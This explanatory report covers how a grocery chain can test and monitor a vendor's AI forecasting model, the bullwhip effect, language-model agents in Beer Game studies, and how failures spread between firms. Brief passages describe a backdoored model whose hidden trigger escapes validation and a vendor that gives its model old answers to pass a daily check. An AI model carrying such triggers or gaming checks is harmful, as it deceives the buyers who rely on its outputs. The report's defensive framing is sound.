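In an acceptance test, the vendor's product must meet an agreed standard before the buyer pays for it or relies on it. The grocery chain could run a backtest in which it releases each day's sales to the vendor only after receiving the forecast for that day. This tests the model on the chain's own products without requiring the vendor to reveal how the model works. The contract should set the pass mark before the test, with limits on both the average cost and the worst losses.

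A pass shows how the model performed on those products in that year. If the chain shares detailed scores and reuses the same data for every retest, the vendor may end up tuning the model to the test. The chain should therefore keep some products back for later retests.

The test also can't rule out a hidden trigger. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research in which an attacker could use chosen inputs to control a maliciously trained model that had passed standard validation. If one of the million possible six-digit promotion codes made the forecaster triple its output, a test with 10,000 different codes would have a 1% chance of finding it.

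Advance notice of changes gives the buyer time to repeat the test before an update takes effect. Thirty days' notice would leave room for a parallel run of at least 16 days. Urgent security fixes would require same-day notice instead. The contract has to define what counts as a change, or the vendor may decide that retraining the model or switching data suppliers doesn't count. Even a well-written clause works only if the vendor knows about the change and reports it.

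### Vendor staff and audits

A vendor's engineers may need access to the chain's systems to install software or fix faults. An engineer who changes the delivery-time setting from four days to six adds about 213 units to the store's next order without changing the model. The chain should therefore give each engineer a personal account, limited to the agreed task and period, and log what the account does. The log records which account made a change but not who was using it. The LiteLLM malware collected the kinds of keys and passwords that support engineers use, so the chain should also require a second proof of identity at each login.

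A right to audit lets the buyer, or an assessor acting for it, inspect the vendor's records. An audit can show whether the vendor tests its updates and removes old accounts, but only for the records and dates the auditor examines. It also doesn't cover the vendor's own suppliers unless the vendor has secured similar rights from them. Melina Beykou argues in RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* that buyers may lack the bargaining power or technical insight to look further up the chain, while each supplier can reasonably say it is only one link. The contract should at least require the vendor to report security incidents promptly, including incidents at its suppliers.

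### When the vendor silently replaces the forecaster

Suppose the vendor replaces the grocery chain's hosted forecaster one Tuesday afternoon but keeps the same version number. The forecasts still arrive on time. The new model is more accurate on average across all the vendor's customers, but its forecasts are 10% too low for 200 of the chain's products. If the product in the worked example is one of them, its order-up-to level falls by 50 units, and the store orders 54 that evening instead of 104.

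| Check | Would it catch the replacement? |
|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Only if the vendor issues a new list and someone compares it with the old one |
| Signature | No; the chain never receives the file, and the vendor could sign the new model too |
| Safe file format | No |
| Pinned version | No; the vendor controls what runs under the version number |
| Acceptance test | Not if the chain ran it only at purchase; yes if it repeats part of it every day |
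| Notice of changes | Only if the vendor gives notice |
| Limits on vendor staff access | No; the vendor makes the change on its own computers |
| Audit | Perhaps months later, from the vendor's release records |

To repeat part of the acceptance test, the chain saves the sales histories of a few hundred products and the forecasts the approved model made from them. Every evening at seven, an hour before the orders leave, it sends the same histories to the service through a test account. Because the inputs are identical, if a forecast that was 100 is now 90, the cause is a change in the service rather than customer demand. A new model would probably give slightly different figures even for products it forecasts well, so the test would expose the swap even if the sample included few of the 200 affected products.

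The chain then holds its orders, or calculates them with a simple rule, while it asks the vendor what happened and reruns the full backtest. Speed matters because losses of £50 a day for each affected product would reach the chain's £50,000 limit in five days, long before the 29-day alarm on forecast errors went off.

Forecasts in the daily check can shift slightly when hardware or supporting software changes, so the chain should send the saved histories several times during the acceptance test to learn how much the results normally vary. If the vendor retrains the model every night, the forecasts will change each time, and the chain will need a tolerance or a fixed reference version. A dishonest vendor could also recognise the saved histories and return the old answers. Resending some of last week's real requests makes that harder.

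### How much vendors should disclose

Vendors have reasons to resist requests for information. Cesarano and Monperrus mention data licences that forbid disclosure, training methods that are trade secrets, and the risk of greater legal liability. A vendor can also argue that a full list of components would show attackers where to look for weaknesses. This objection is stronger for a published list than for one a customer keeps confidential, although each extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

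The grocery chain doesn't need most of these secrets. It has little use for the vendor's training code. It does need to know which components it depends on, what period the training data cover (so that it doesn't test the model on sales from a period it has already learned about), whether its own sales will help train forecasts for rivals, and when any of this changes. Several compromises could provide this information:

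- The vendor keeps the full bill of materials but answers specific questions within a day, such as whether it uses a compromised version of LiteLLM.
- An independent assessor examines the training records in confidence and reports only whether they meet agreed conditions.
- The vendor signs a statement about a single fact, such as the last date in the training data, and reveals nothing else.

Cesarano and Monperrus favour the signed statements, which they call minimal-disclosure attestations, but say no common format or procedure for them exists yet. A vendor can sign a false statement, though the signature would help the buyer hold the vendor responsible later. Answers to specific questions are probably the easiest of the three to obtain, because they require no new technology and cost the vendor little.

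Beykou argues that requirements should match the stakes. By that standard, a tool that drafts product descriptions needs few conditions, while a forecasting tool that determines orders without approval should come with notice of changes, retesting and access to the previous version. Cesarano and Monperrus expect vendors to disclose little without contractual or legal pressure, and a small retailer can apply little of it. But acceptance tests and the daily check with saved histories reveal nothing about how the model works, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse them. If a vendor refuses, the chain can use that vendor's forecasts only for a few products whose combined losses would stay within the £50,000 limit.

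## Measuring how ordering errors grow along a chain

Suppose the grocery store usually sells 100 units a day and one day sells 120. It forecasts demand as the average of the last ten days, so the forecast rises by 2 units and the order-up-to level, which covers five days, rises by 10. The store orders the 120 units it sold plus 10 more. The depot and the national centre follow the same rule. The depot receives an order for 130 units instead of 100, raises its forecast by 3 and its order-up-to level by 15, and orders 145. The national centre then orders 167.5 units from the factory.

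Twenty extra sales have led to 67.5 extra units of production. Ten days later, the busy day drops out of the averages and the error reverses. The store orders 90 units, the depot 70 and the national centre 32.5, although customers still want 100.

This growing variability is called the bullwhip effect. It differs from a steady forecast bias, which shifts the target once but doesn't make orders more variable after that.

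### Four causes

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, argued that the effect can arise even when every manager acts sensibly. They gave four causes:

- **Demand signal processing.** Each stage treats the orders it receives as news about future demand, as in the example above.
- **Order batching.** If the store orders 700 units once a week instead of about 100 a day, the depot sees six days of nothing and then a large order. The variance of daily orders is about 150 times that of customer demand.
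- **Price fluctuations.** A supplier's discount leads customers to buy several weeks' stock at once and then stop ordering.
- **Rationing.** If the national centre is short and divides its stock in proportion to orders, a depot that needs 1,000 units has a reason to ask for 2,000. The extra demand vanishes when supplies recover.

Automation doesn't remove ordering errors. A replenishment model trained on data from a shortage, when the national centre shipped half of every order, could learn to order twice what is needed.

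### A lower bound on the growth

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much the first cause adds. For the store, let *L* be the protection interval and *p* the number of past days in the average. If the safety stock is constant and each day's demand is independent of the last, the steps are as follows:

1. The forecast is the average of the last *p* days of sales, and the target is *L* times the forecast plus the safety stock.
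2. Each order replaces the latest day's sales and adds any change in the target.
3. From one day to the next, the average gains the latest day and loses the oldest. The forecast therefore changes by (latest − oldest)/*p*, and the target by *L*/*p* × (latest − oldest).
4. The order is then (1 + *L*/*p*) × latest − (*L*/*p*) × oldest.
5. The two days are independent, so their variances add once each multiplier has been squared. The ratio of order variance to demand variance is (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)².

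Multiplying out the squares gives the bound:

order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

The two sides are equal when safety stock is constant, as assumed here. A store that also recalculates its safety stock from recent errors changes its target more, so its orders vary more.

For *L* = 5 and *p* = 10, the ratio is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The standard deviation is 20 units for customer demand and about 32 for the store's orders. Three stages place orders (the factory only produces), so the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.5³, or about 15.6. The national centre's orders therefore have a standard deviation of at least 79 units.

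Multiplying the ratios still understates the growth in this example, because the orders that reach the depot are no longer independent. An order that is too large is followed ten days later by one that is too small, and the depot's ten-day average amplifies both errors. Following the rule exactly through three stages gives a ratio of about 24 and a standard deviation of 98. With a mean of 100, the rule would call for a negative order on about 15% of days. The formula treats these as returns, which a real factory might not accept, so it becomes less realistic as the swings get larger.

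Sharing the till data reduces the growth. Each stage still passes on the order it receives, but if every stage forecasts from customer demand, the changes in their targets add up instead of multiplying. The three protection intervals then have the same effect as a single 15-day interval, and the ratio is 1 + 3 + 4.5 = 8.5.

Faster delivery also lowers the bound. If goods took two days to arrive at each stage instead of four, *L* would be 3, and the bound over three stages would fall from 15.6 to about 5.6 even without shared data.

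### Why a faster forecast amplifies more

A longer average makes orders steadier but is slower to reflect a real change in demand. The last column of this table shows the forecast five days after demand falls permanently from 100 units to 80.

| Days averaged | Growth per stage | Over three stages | If all see customer demand | Forecast after five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.4 | 41 | 14.5 | 86 |
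| 10 | 2.5 | 15.6 | 8.5 | 90 |
| 30 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 97 |

With a 30-day average, orders vary far less, but the store keeps overestimating demand for a month after it falls. Sharing the till data makes little difference with an average this long, because each stage adds little variation of its own.

A machine-learning model has no fixed *p*, but one that gives heavy weight to the last few days behaves like a short average. Tuning the model to respond quickly may improve the store's accuracy score while raising factory costs that the score doesn't measure. The firm should therefore calculate both each model's forecast error and the variance of the orders it would have placed.

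### Firms that smooth their orders

Real firms don't always amplify swings in demand. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) found the effect in US wholesale industries, but not in most retail or manufacturing industries. Industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth it, as a factory does when it builds up stock before a peak. Industry totals may hide part of the effect, since one firm's surge can offset another's lull.

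In *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray and Mendelson (2015) found that production varied more than sales for 99% of the 162 car models they studied. Yet for three quarters of the models, production would have varied at least 5% more if the manufacturer had not deliberately smoothed it.

The grocery store could smooth its orders by correcting only part of a shortfall each day, though it would then need more safety stock. Because firms differ so much, the chain should measure its own ratio before assuming it matches the formula.

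### Language models in the Beer Game

Ordering agents add another source of variation, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers have mostly tested them in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and decide each week how many cases of beer to order. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. Orders and goods take weeks to arrive, and only the retailer sees customer demand. In the standard version, customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight after that.

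Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models. Each agent saw only its own stock, unfilled orders and deliveries. The researchers ran each setup 30 times over 25 weeks with identical demand:

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
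| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

The study's text gives the range of variation as 26% to 45%, which leaves out the 52% listed in its table for Llama 4 Maverick. Either way, a firm that judged GPT-5 mini by its average cost could face a run that cost more than twice as much.

For comparison, the researchers used games played by 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. Over 20 weeks, the groups averaged $3,207 after the researchers excluded one that had spent $208,920. The best agents averaged $652, about 80% less, with a spending limit and a feed of customer demand. (The text names the model as Qwen-3 4B, but the detailed table lists Qwen2.5 3B.)

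A few expensive games raise the students' average cost. Their median cost was $1,735, lower than GPT-5 mini's mean of $2,142 without any help. The best agents' costs were 62% below the student median. The study lists fewer student results for the 25-week game. It reports a mean of $6,739, but the six results it lists average $6,239. The lowest of the six was $1,582.50, almost exactly Qwen-3 4B's mean.

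The choice of model mattered most. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, while Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Long and colleagues also reworded the goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of stock and backlog costs, which cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but in their table costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen2.5 3B, and fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick. Agents therefore need retesting after even a small change to their instructions.

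### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues use the term agent bullwhip for the growth, up the chain or over time, in how much agents' orders differ between runs with identical demand. Let σ²(*k*, *t*) be the variance, across runs, of the order that stage *k* places in week *t*. Agent bullwhip occurs up the chain when

σ²(*k*, *t*) ÷ σ²(*k* − 1, *t*) > 1

and over time when

σ²(*k*, *t* + 1) ÷ σ²(*k*, *t*) > 1

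Suppose the grocery chain replays the same sales four times. On day 15, the store's agent orders 96, 100, 100 and 104 units in the four runs, and the depot's agent orders 84, 100, 100 and 116. The variances are 8 for the store and 128 for the depot, so the ratio of depot to store variance is 16. The ordinary bullwhip effect instead compares orders on different days within one run. An agent whose orders varied widely from day to day, but were the same in every run, would cause a severe ordinary bullwhip and no agent bullwhip.

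With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew from week to week. An agent that orders a few extra cases in week 3 has different stock in week 6, so it places a different order then.

The pattern persisted when customers wanted exactly four cases every week. Because demand was constant, the variation must have come from the agents' own decisions and how those decisions passed along the chain.

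A simplified model in the study's appendix explains the growth. Each agent follows an order-up-to rule but sets its target with a random error, which has standard deviation σ. A target that is 10 units too high today adds 10 units to today's order and takes 10 off tomorrow's. Each order therefore contains two independent errors, and the store's order variance is 2σ² even if customers always buy the same amount. Each stage above adds its own 2σ² and multiplies the variance it receives by at least a factor Γ:

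Γ = 1 + 2*L*λ + 2*L*²λ²/(2 − λ)

Here λ is the weight of the newest order in the forecast. The forecast uses exponential smoothing, so the formula differs slightly from the one for a moving average. If *L* = 5 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 2.26. With an error of σ = 10 units at each stage of the grocery chain, the standard deviation of orders is about 14 units at the store, at least 26 at the depot and at least 41 at the national centre.

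A very slow forecast brings Γ close to 1, which nearly eliminates the ordinary bullwhip. But the agents' errors still accumulate, and the national centre's orders would have a standard deviation of about 24. These figures are rough estimates because the model assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that orders can be negative.

### Why voting didn't help

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order. Extreme orders and large differences between runs remained, and using the median instead gave similar results. They concluded that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, for example overreacting to backlogs or overlooking goods already on order, and that more samples repeated the same mistakes.

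That explains why the orders were bad, but not entirely why they differed between runs. With enough samples, a vote should always produce the same order in the same situation, so runs that start identically should stay identical. Perhaps several quantities were almost equally likely. If an agent chose 8 cases in 52% of samples and 12 in the rest, a vote over 100 samples would still result in 12 about a third of the time. After one such difference, the situations in the runs are no longer the same, and later votes can't make the runs match again.

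### Spending limits and training

A limit on each agent's spending prevents the largest panic orders. In the 20-week games, the limit cut mean costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Variation between Llama 4 Maverick's runs also fell from 46% to 37%. For the cheapest model, the limit saved only about 3%.

Long and colleagues then trained Qwen-3 4B on the game itself. Their method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model play a group of games and compares the resulting costs. It makes decisions that led to lower costs than the group's average more likely, and makes the others less likely. One shared model learned from all four roles, using invented demand that averaged between 5 and 20 cases a week. The researchers then tested it on the standard pattern of four cases rising to eight:

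| Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks | Mean cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Trained as one shared model | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

(The study reports the spending limit's effect on costs as percentages, so the dollar figures in that row are approximate.)

After training, the most expensive of the 30 games cost less than the average game before training. It also cost less than every student game of the same length, though the students hadn't trained on thousands of games. No agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week. These results are strong evidence that much of the instability came from the model's poor grasp of the task and not from unavoidable randomness.

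Training a separate model for each role on that role's costs didn't prevent extreme orders in the later weeks, and the average cost was higher than without training. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about costs across the whole chain. But their best shared model also learned from each agent's own costs, counted from the week of the decision to the end of the game. The main difference may therefore be that the shared model learned from all four roles at once. Either explanation poses a problem for chains of independent firms, which may be unwilling to pool the records that such training requires.

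The spending limit reduced variation about as much as shared training, and a firm can apply it to a model that it can't retrain. Adding the limit to the trained model brought only a small further gain. The researchers set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A grocer would have to estimate that total, and a limit set too low would block orders during a real surge in demand.

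### Are agents steadier than people?

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran a 20-week Beer Game 32 times for each setup, with customer demand drawn at random between 0 and 8 cases, and found that agents' orders were more stable than those of human players. The human results came from experiments at two American universities. Without shared information, the variance of orders was:

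| Players | Mean variance | Median variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 13.9 |
| People, first university | 8,434 | 20.5 |
| People, second university | 1,148 | 30.9 |

Measured by the median, people were about as steady as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. The means differ enormously because a few people placed huge orders. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) found a similar difference in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* when they gave language models the tasks from nine operations experiments. The models usually reproduced the average biases the original studies found in people, but often missed the spread and extremes of human decisions.

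The student results collected by Long and colleagues agree with this. Costs in the 11 student games they kept had a standard deviation of about 93% of the mean, roughly twice the variation of GPT-5 mini. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues compare agents with people, which is what a buyer needs when deciding whether to replace a planning team. Long and colleagues compare an agent with itself and ask why its orders differ, so their study is the one an engineer needs to judge whether those orders are predictable. But the student groups were made up of different people, so their variation doesn't show how consistent one experienced planner would be.

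Steadier agents still amplified demand. Jiang and colleagues found the ordinary bullwhip effect in every setup, and traced it partly to agents giving too little weight to goods already on order. On the evening when the grocery store needed 104 units beyond the 300 it already had on order, an agent that counted only half of those 300 would buy 254. It would probably do much the same the next day, because none of the extra stock would arrive for four days.

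When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model to only the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, that agent's own costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. Upgrading all four agents reduced the total from 751 to 487 with the DeepSeek models and from 642 to 567 with the GPT models.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several ordering problems and found the bullwhip effect in all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest effect, with ratios of 19.2 and 28.6, although it had been the least biased when choosing stock for a single sales period. These are ratios of standard deviations, so they must be squared to compare them with the formula's 2.5, which is a ratio of variances. Squaring 19.2 gives about 370.

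Good results in the Beer Game don't guarantee good results elsewhere. In *AIM-Bench*, GPT-4o had one of the lowest costs in the game, where delivery times are fixed. When delivery times varied, it had the highest cost of the five models, more than three times that of GPT-4.1.

The software around the model also matters. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of prompting and organising the model in an agent that played the retailer, while fixed formulas ran the other stages. Having several copies of the model discuss each decision gave the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because costs vary a lot between runs, but a method that works with one model needs to be tested again with another.

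### When sharing information helps

Findings also differ on what information agents should have. In the games run by Long and colleagues, telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs for every model, by between 7% and 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. Information about stock levels and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing every agent the stock and backlogs at all stages reduced order variance in every setup.

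Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- **Demand.** Long and colleagues' customers doubled their purchases in week 5. An agent higher up the chain that saw this at once could avoid misreading later orders. In Jiang and colleagues' game, demand varied around a fixed average, so one week's sales said little about the next.
- **Measure.** Long and colleagues mainly report costs, and Jiang and colleagues mainly order variance. An agent can order steadily and still hold too much stock.
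- **Instructions.** Jiang and colleagues told agents with shared information to make "globally optimal decisions", and told the others to rely only on local information. Some of the improvement may have come from the change of goal.

In *AIM-Bench*, giving agents information about their partners reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's two ratios from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero because it began to copy its partners' orders. A low ratio can therefore mean that an agent has stopped responding to its own situation, so the firm should also check shortages and costs.

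The safest first step for the grocery chain is to share its till data, which both the formula and Long and colleagues' results support. The chain should also share stock data only if a test with its own agents shows a benefit.

### Measuring it in a real chain

The detailed results above come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may order better, but these experiments don't show whether they do. The Beer Game also leaves out much of a grocer's work. It has one product that never spoils, a single line of stages and a factory with unlimited supplies. Its customers wait for missing goods instead of going to another shop. The measures of how ordering errors grow are safer to apply to a real chain than the dollar figures are.

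The grocery chain can start with its own records, dividing the variance of each stage's orders for a product by the variance of customer sales of that product over the same period. If a stage orders once a week, the chain needs to use weekly totals, or batching will dominate the result. If the ratio jumps between the depot and the national centre, the chain can look for a cause there.

Testing an ordering agent takes repeated runs, again on an isolated copy of the system:

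1. Fix customer demand at 100 units a day. Once stock has settled, the order-up-to rule orders exactly 100 units every day, so any other quantity is the agent's doing.
2. Replay the same real sales in every run and record how much the orders differ at each stage and on each day.
3. Connect all the agents that will work together, since a better agent at one stage can raise the total cost.
4. Compare the worst run, as well as the average, with the simple rule and the firm's loss limit (though 30 runs are too few to rule out rare failures).

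If other firms run some of the stages, the test has to simulate those firms' orders. Zhang and colleagues found that language models often miss people's extreme decisions, so these models are risky stand-ins for human buyers. Replaying the largest orders those firms have placed would test the agent against a real panic.

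## Estimating how a failure spreads between firms

A failure at one firm can reach others in two ways. A supplier may stop delivering, so its customers run out of goods and have to stop too. Or many firms may have a common-cause failure, in which they all fail on the same day because they rely on the same vendor, component or data source. The damage from a stoppage depends mostly on how much stock each firm holds and whether it can buy elsewhere, while the damage from a common-cause failure depends on how many firms share the weak point. Both can happen without the growing order swings that appear in the Beer Game, although a stoppage can set off those swings.

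### A stoppage passed from supplier to customer

Suppose ransomware shuts down the factory's planning system, and the factory makes nothing for eight days. The national centre, the depot and the store each hold three days' stock, and no other factory makes the product. For each stage:

days stopped = days without deliveries − days of stock (or zero, if that is negative)

| Stage | Days without deliveries | Days of stock | Days stopped |
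|---|---|---|---|
| National centre | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Depot | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Store | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Delivery times delay the gap but don't shorten it. Goods already on the road keep arriving for four days after each stage stops shipping, so the store misses its first delivery on day 19. By then the factory has been running again for ten days, so a manager could easily think the problem was over.

All customers are still supplied in this example, because the three stages together use eight days' stock to replace the eight days of missing production. If the factory can make 110 units a day and demand is 100, it needs 80 days to replace the 800 units used. If a second eight-day stoppage began before any rebuilding, the store would have one day's stock and the other stages none, so the store's shelf would be empty for seven days.

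Three days' stock is also more than the ordering rule provides. The store's 74 units of safety stock cover less than a day of average sales. If every stage held only that much, the store would be out of stock for almost six days.

Some goods can't be stockpiled. In May 2025 ransomware hit Peter Green Chilled, a British distributor of refrigerated food, and left it unable to take new orders. Computer Weekly's *Retail cyber attacks hit food distributor Peter Green Chilled* reports that one supplier, The Black Farmer, had fresh products stuck in the distributor's warehouses and another delivery at a port. Its founder said he would have to throw the fresh products away within a couple of days and could lose up to £100,000.

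### What substitutes, rationing and shared suppliers change

A substitute helps even if it can supply only part of what is missing. If a second factory can provide 40 units a day from the start, the national centre draws 60 units a day from its stock instead of 100, so its 300 units last five days instead of three. For the remaining three days, it ships 40 units a day. The depot's own stock covers the resulting shortfall of 180 units, so neither the depot nor the store stops.

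Rationing can reduce shortages by directing stock to the depots that need it most. Suppose the national centre supplies two depots of equal size, one with seven days' stock and the other with one. If it splits its remaining stock evenly, both depots face a five-day gap in supply. The well-stocked depot finishes with two days' stock left, and the other runs out for four days. Sending two days' supply from the first depot's share to the second halves the shortage to two days. To do this, the centre needs to know how much stock each depot really has, but a depot that expects rationing has a reason to understate it.

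Shared suppliers can undo the benefit of a substitute. If a factory and its substitute buy their packaging from the same firm, a stoppage there shuts both. Production that needs many inputs is also vulnerable, because one missing part can halt the whole line. A factory with ten essential suppliers, each independently out of action on 1% of days, would be missing at least one input on 9.6% of days if it held no stock.

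### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

Stoppages also spread from customers to their suppliers, who lose orders. Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Its factories stopped production from 1 September and began a phased restart on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It also estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations. It expected Jaguar Land Rover to bear more than half of the cost, with the rest falling on suppliers, dealers and local businesses. The Centre used a model to produce these figures rather than adding up the firms' accounts, but official statistics support the scale. The Office for National Statistics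 recorded a 28.6% fall in UK vehicle production that September.

A parts maker in this position has plenty of stock but no income, so how long it survives depends on its cash. If its wages, rent and other fixed costs come to £40,000 a day and it has £600,000 in the bank, it can last 15 days. The 37 days from the shutdown until production began to restart would cost it £1.48 million. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover in late September, partly to support its suppliers, and the company later offered to pay some of them in advance.

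Public accounts of this attack concern ordinary business systems and don't describe a faulty or manipulated AI model. A retailer that stopped placing orders because its ordering system failed would affect its suppliers in much the same way.

### How far real shocks have spread

Economists usually measure how failures spread between firms by studying natural disasters, because a hurricane hits a supplier regardless of how well its customers are run. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) compared listed American firms that had a supplier in a major disaster area between 1978 and 2013 with firms that had none. Sales growth at the affected customers fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, and each dollar of sales the suppliers lost was associated with about $2.40 of lost sales at their customers. The damage came mainly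 from suppliers of specialised inputs, which Barrot and Sauvagnat identified by their research spending, patents and the type of goods they sold. Other suppliers to the same customers suffered too, although no disaster had hit them directly.

American firms have to report only customers that account for at least a tenth of their sales, so the study misses many smaller links. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) used fuller data, a Japanese credit agency's records of who bought from whom. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, sales growth was almost 4 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area and about 3 points lower at firms with a customer there. Firms two links away suffered as well. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that the disaster cut Japan's economic growth over the following year by 0.47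 percentage points, even though the four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of national output.

A cyberattack can spread in the same way. NotPetya was destructive software that entered companies in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It shut down the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) compares customers of the firms NotPetya hit with similar firms that had no such supplier. It estimates the customers' lost profits at about $7.3 billion, roughly four times the losses of the firms hit directly. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, and many borrowed from their banks to cope.

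NotPetya involved both kinds of spread. The accounting program was a common cause of failure at the firms that had installed it, and their stoppages then disrupted customers who might never have heard of the program.

These studies report averages, which say little about which firm would do the most harm if it stopped. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) addressed that in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*. They used Hungarian tax records to map sales between 91,595 firms, and simulated the failure of each one. Their index for firm *i* is:

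index of *i* = sum over all firms *j* of (share of total sales of *j*) × (share of production that *j* loses if *i* fails)

Suppose an economy has three firms with 20%, 30% and 50% of sales, and that when the smallest fails, the middle one loses half its production and the largest loses none. The smallest firm's index is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.35, well above its 20% share of sales.

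In the Hungarian data, 32 firms (0.035% of the total) each had an index of about 0.23, so the failure of any one of them would affect about 23% of national production. Their position in the network, particularly whether other firms could operate without what they sold, mattered more than their size. Diem and colleagues simulated these failures rather than observing them, and the results depend on assumptions about which inputs are essential. Still, they give the grocery chain a good reason not to rank its suppliers by how much it spends with them. Losing a firm that sells it £20,000 worth of labels a year could stop more products than losing one that sells it £2 million of tinned fruit.

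### Which of these findings apply to AI failures

NotPetya is the nearest precedent for an outage of an AI service, because it left factories and goods intact and disabled only the systems that managed them. If the grocery chain's ordering system goes down and nobody can send orders another way, its suppliers lose sales, as Jaguar Land Rover's did. The finding that damage is greatest where substitutes are scarce held for both storms and malicious software, so it should also apply to AI outages. The finding that harm can reach firms two links away should apply too.

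The sizes of the effects are much less likely to apply to AI failures. The fourfold loss applies to the customers of particular firms in 2017, and a six-hour outage of a forecasting service might cause no measurable loss. The disaster studies also cover damage that can take months to repair, whereas a firm can sometimes restore an earlier version of its software in a day.

A wrong forecast is even harder to compare with an earthquake, because the firm keeps trading and its customers receive fewer goods instead of none. Nobody declares an emergency, looks for another supplier or starts rationing. An earthquake also leaves firms in other regions unaffected and able to help, whereas a bad model update can reach all of a vendor's customers at once. In that case, the firm needs to estimate the common cause directly.

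### Twenty retailers and one vendor

Suppose 20 retailers each run their own ordering system, and each system fails on 1% of days, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly *k* of them fail on a given day is:

C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*)

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* retailers from 20. Adding the results for 10 to 20 failures gives a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so at least half of the retailers would fail together about once in 1.6 trillion years.

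If all 20 retailers rent the system from one vendor that fails on 1% of days, their systems all fail together three to four times a year. Each retailer's system fails as often as before, so none would notice a difference in its own records.

| Arrangement | Average number down per day | Chance that at least 10 fail | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate systems | 0.2 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
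| One shared vendor | 0.2 | 1% | 1% |
| Two vendors with 10 retailers each | 0.2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| Four vendors with five retailers each | 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.000001% |

Splitting the retailers between two vendors doubles the chance that at least half the retailers fail, because a failure at either vendor is enough. It also makes a failure of all the retailers 100 times less likely. With four vendors, both chances are small. These estimates hold only if the vendors don't share a cloud host or a software library, which a buyer would have to check.

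Real systems usually fall somewhere between fully separate and fully shared. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each system's failures comes from a cause that affects all the systems at once. With β = 10%, a shared failure occurs on 0.1% of days, so all 20 retailers fail together about once every 2.7 years. These shared failures are only a tenth of each retailer's failures, but they account for practically all the risk of a mass failure.

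A shared vendor may still be the better choice for each retailer. If a specialist vendor failed on only 0.1% of days, every retailer would have a tenth as many bad days as it had with its own system. But all 20 retailers would fail on the same days, so shoppers and suppliers couldn't switch to another supermarket, as they can when only one fails. A retailer that looks only at its own reliability will therefore tend to undervalue variety among vendors.

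### Attacks on shared software vendors

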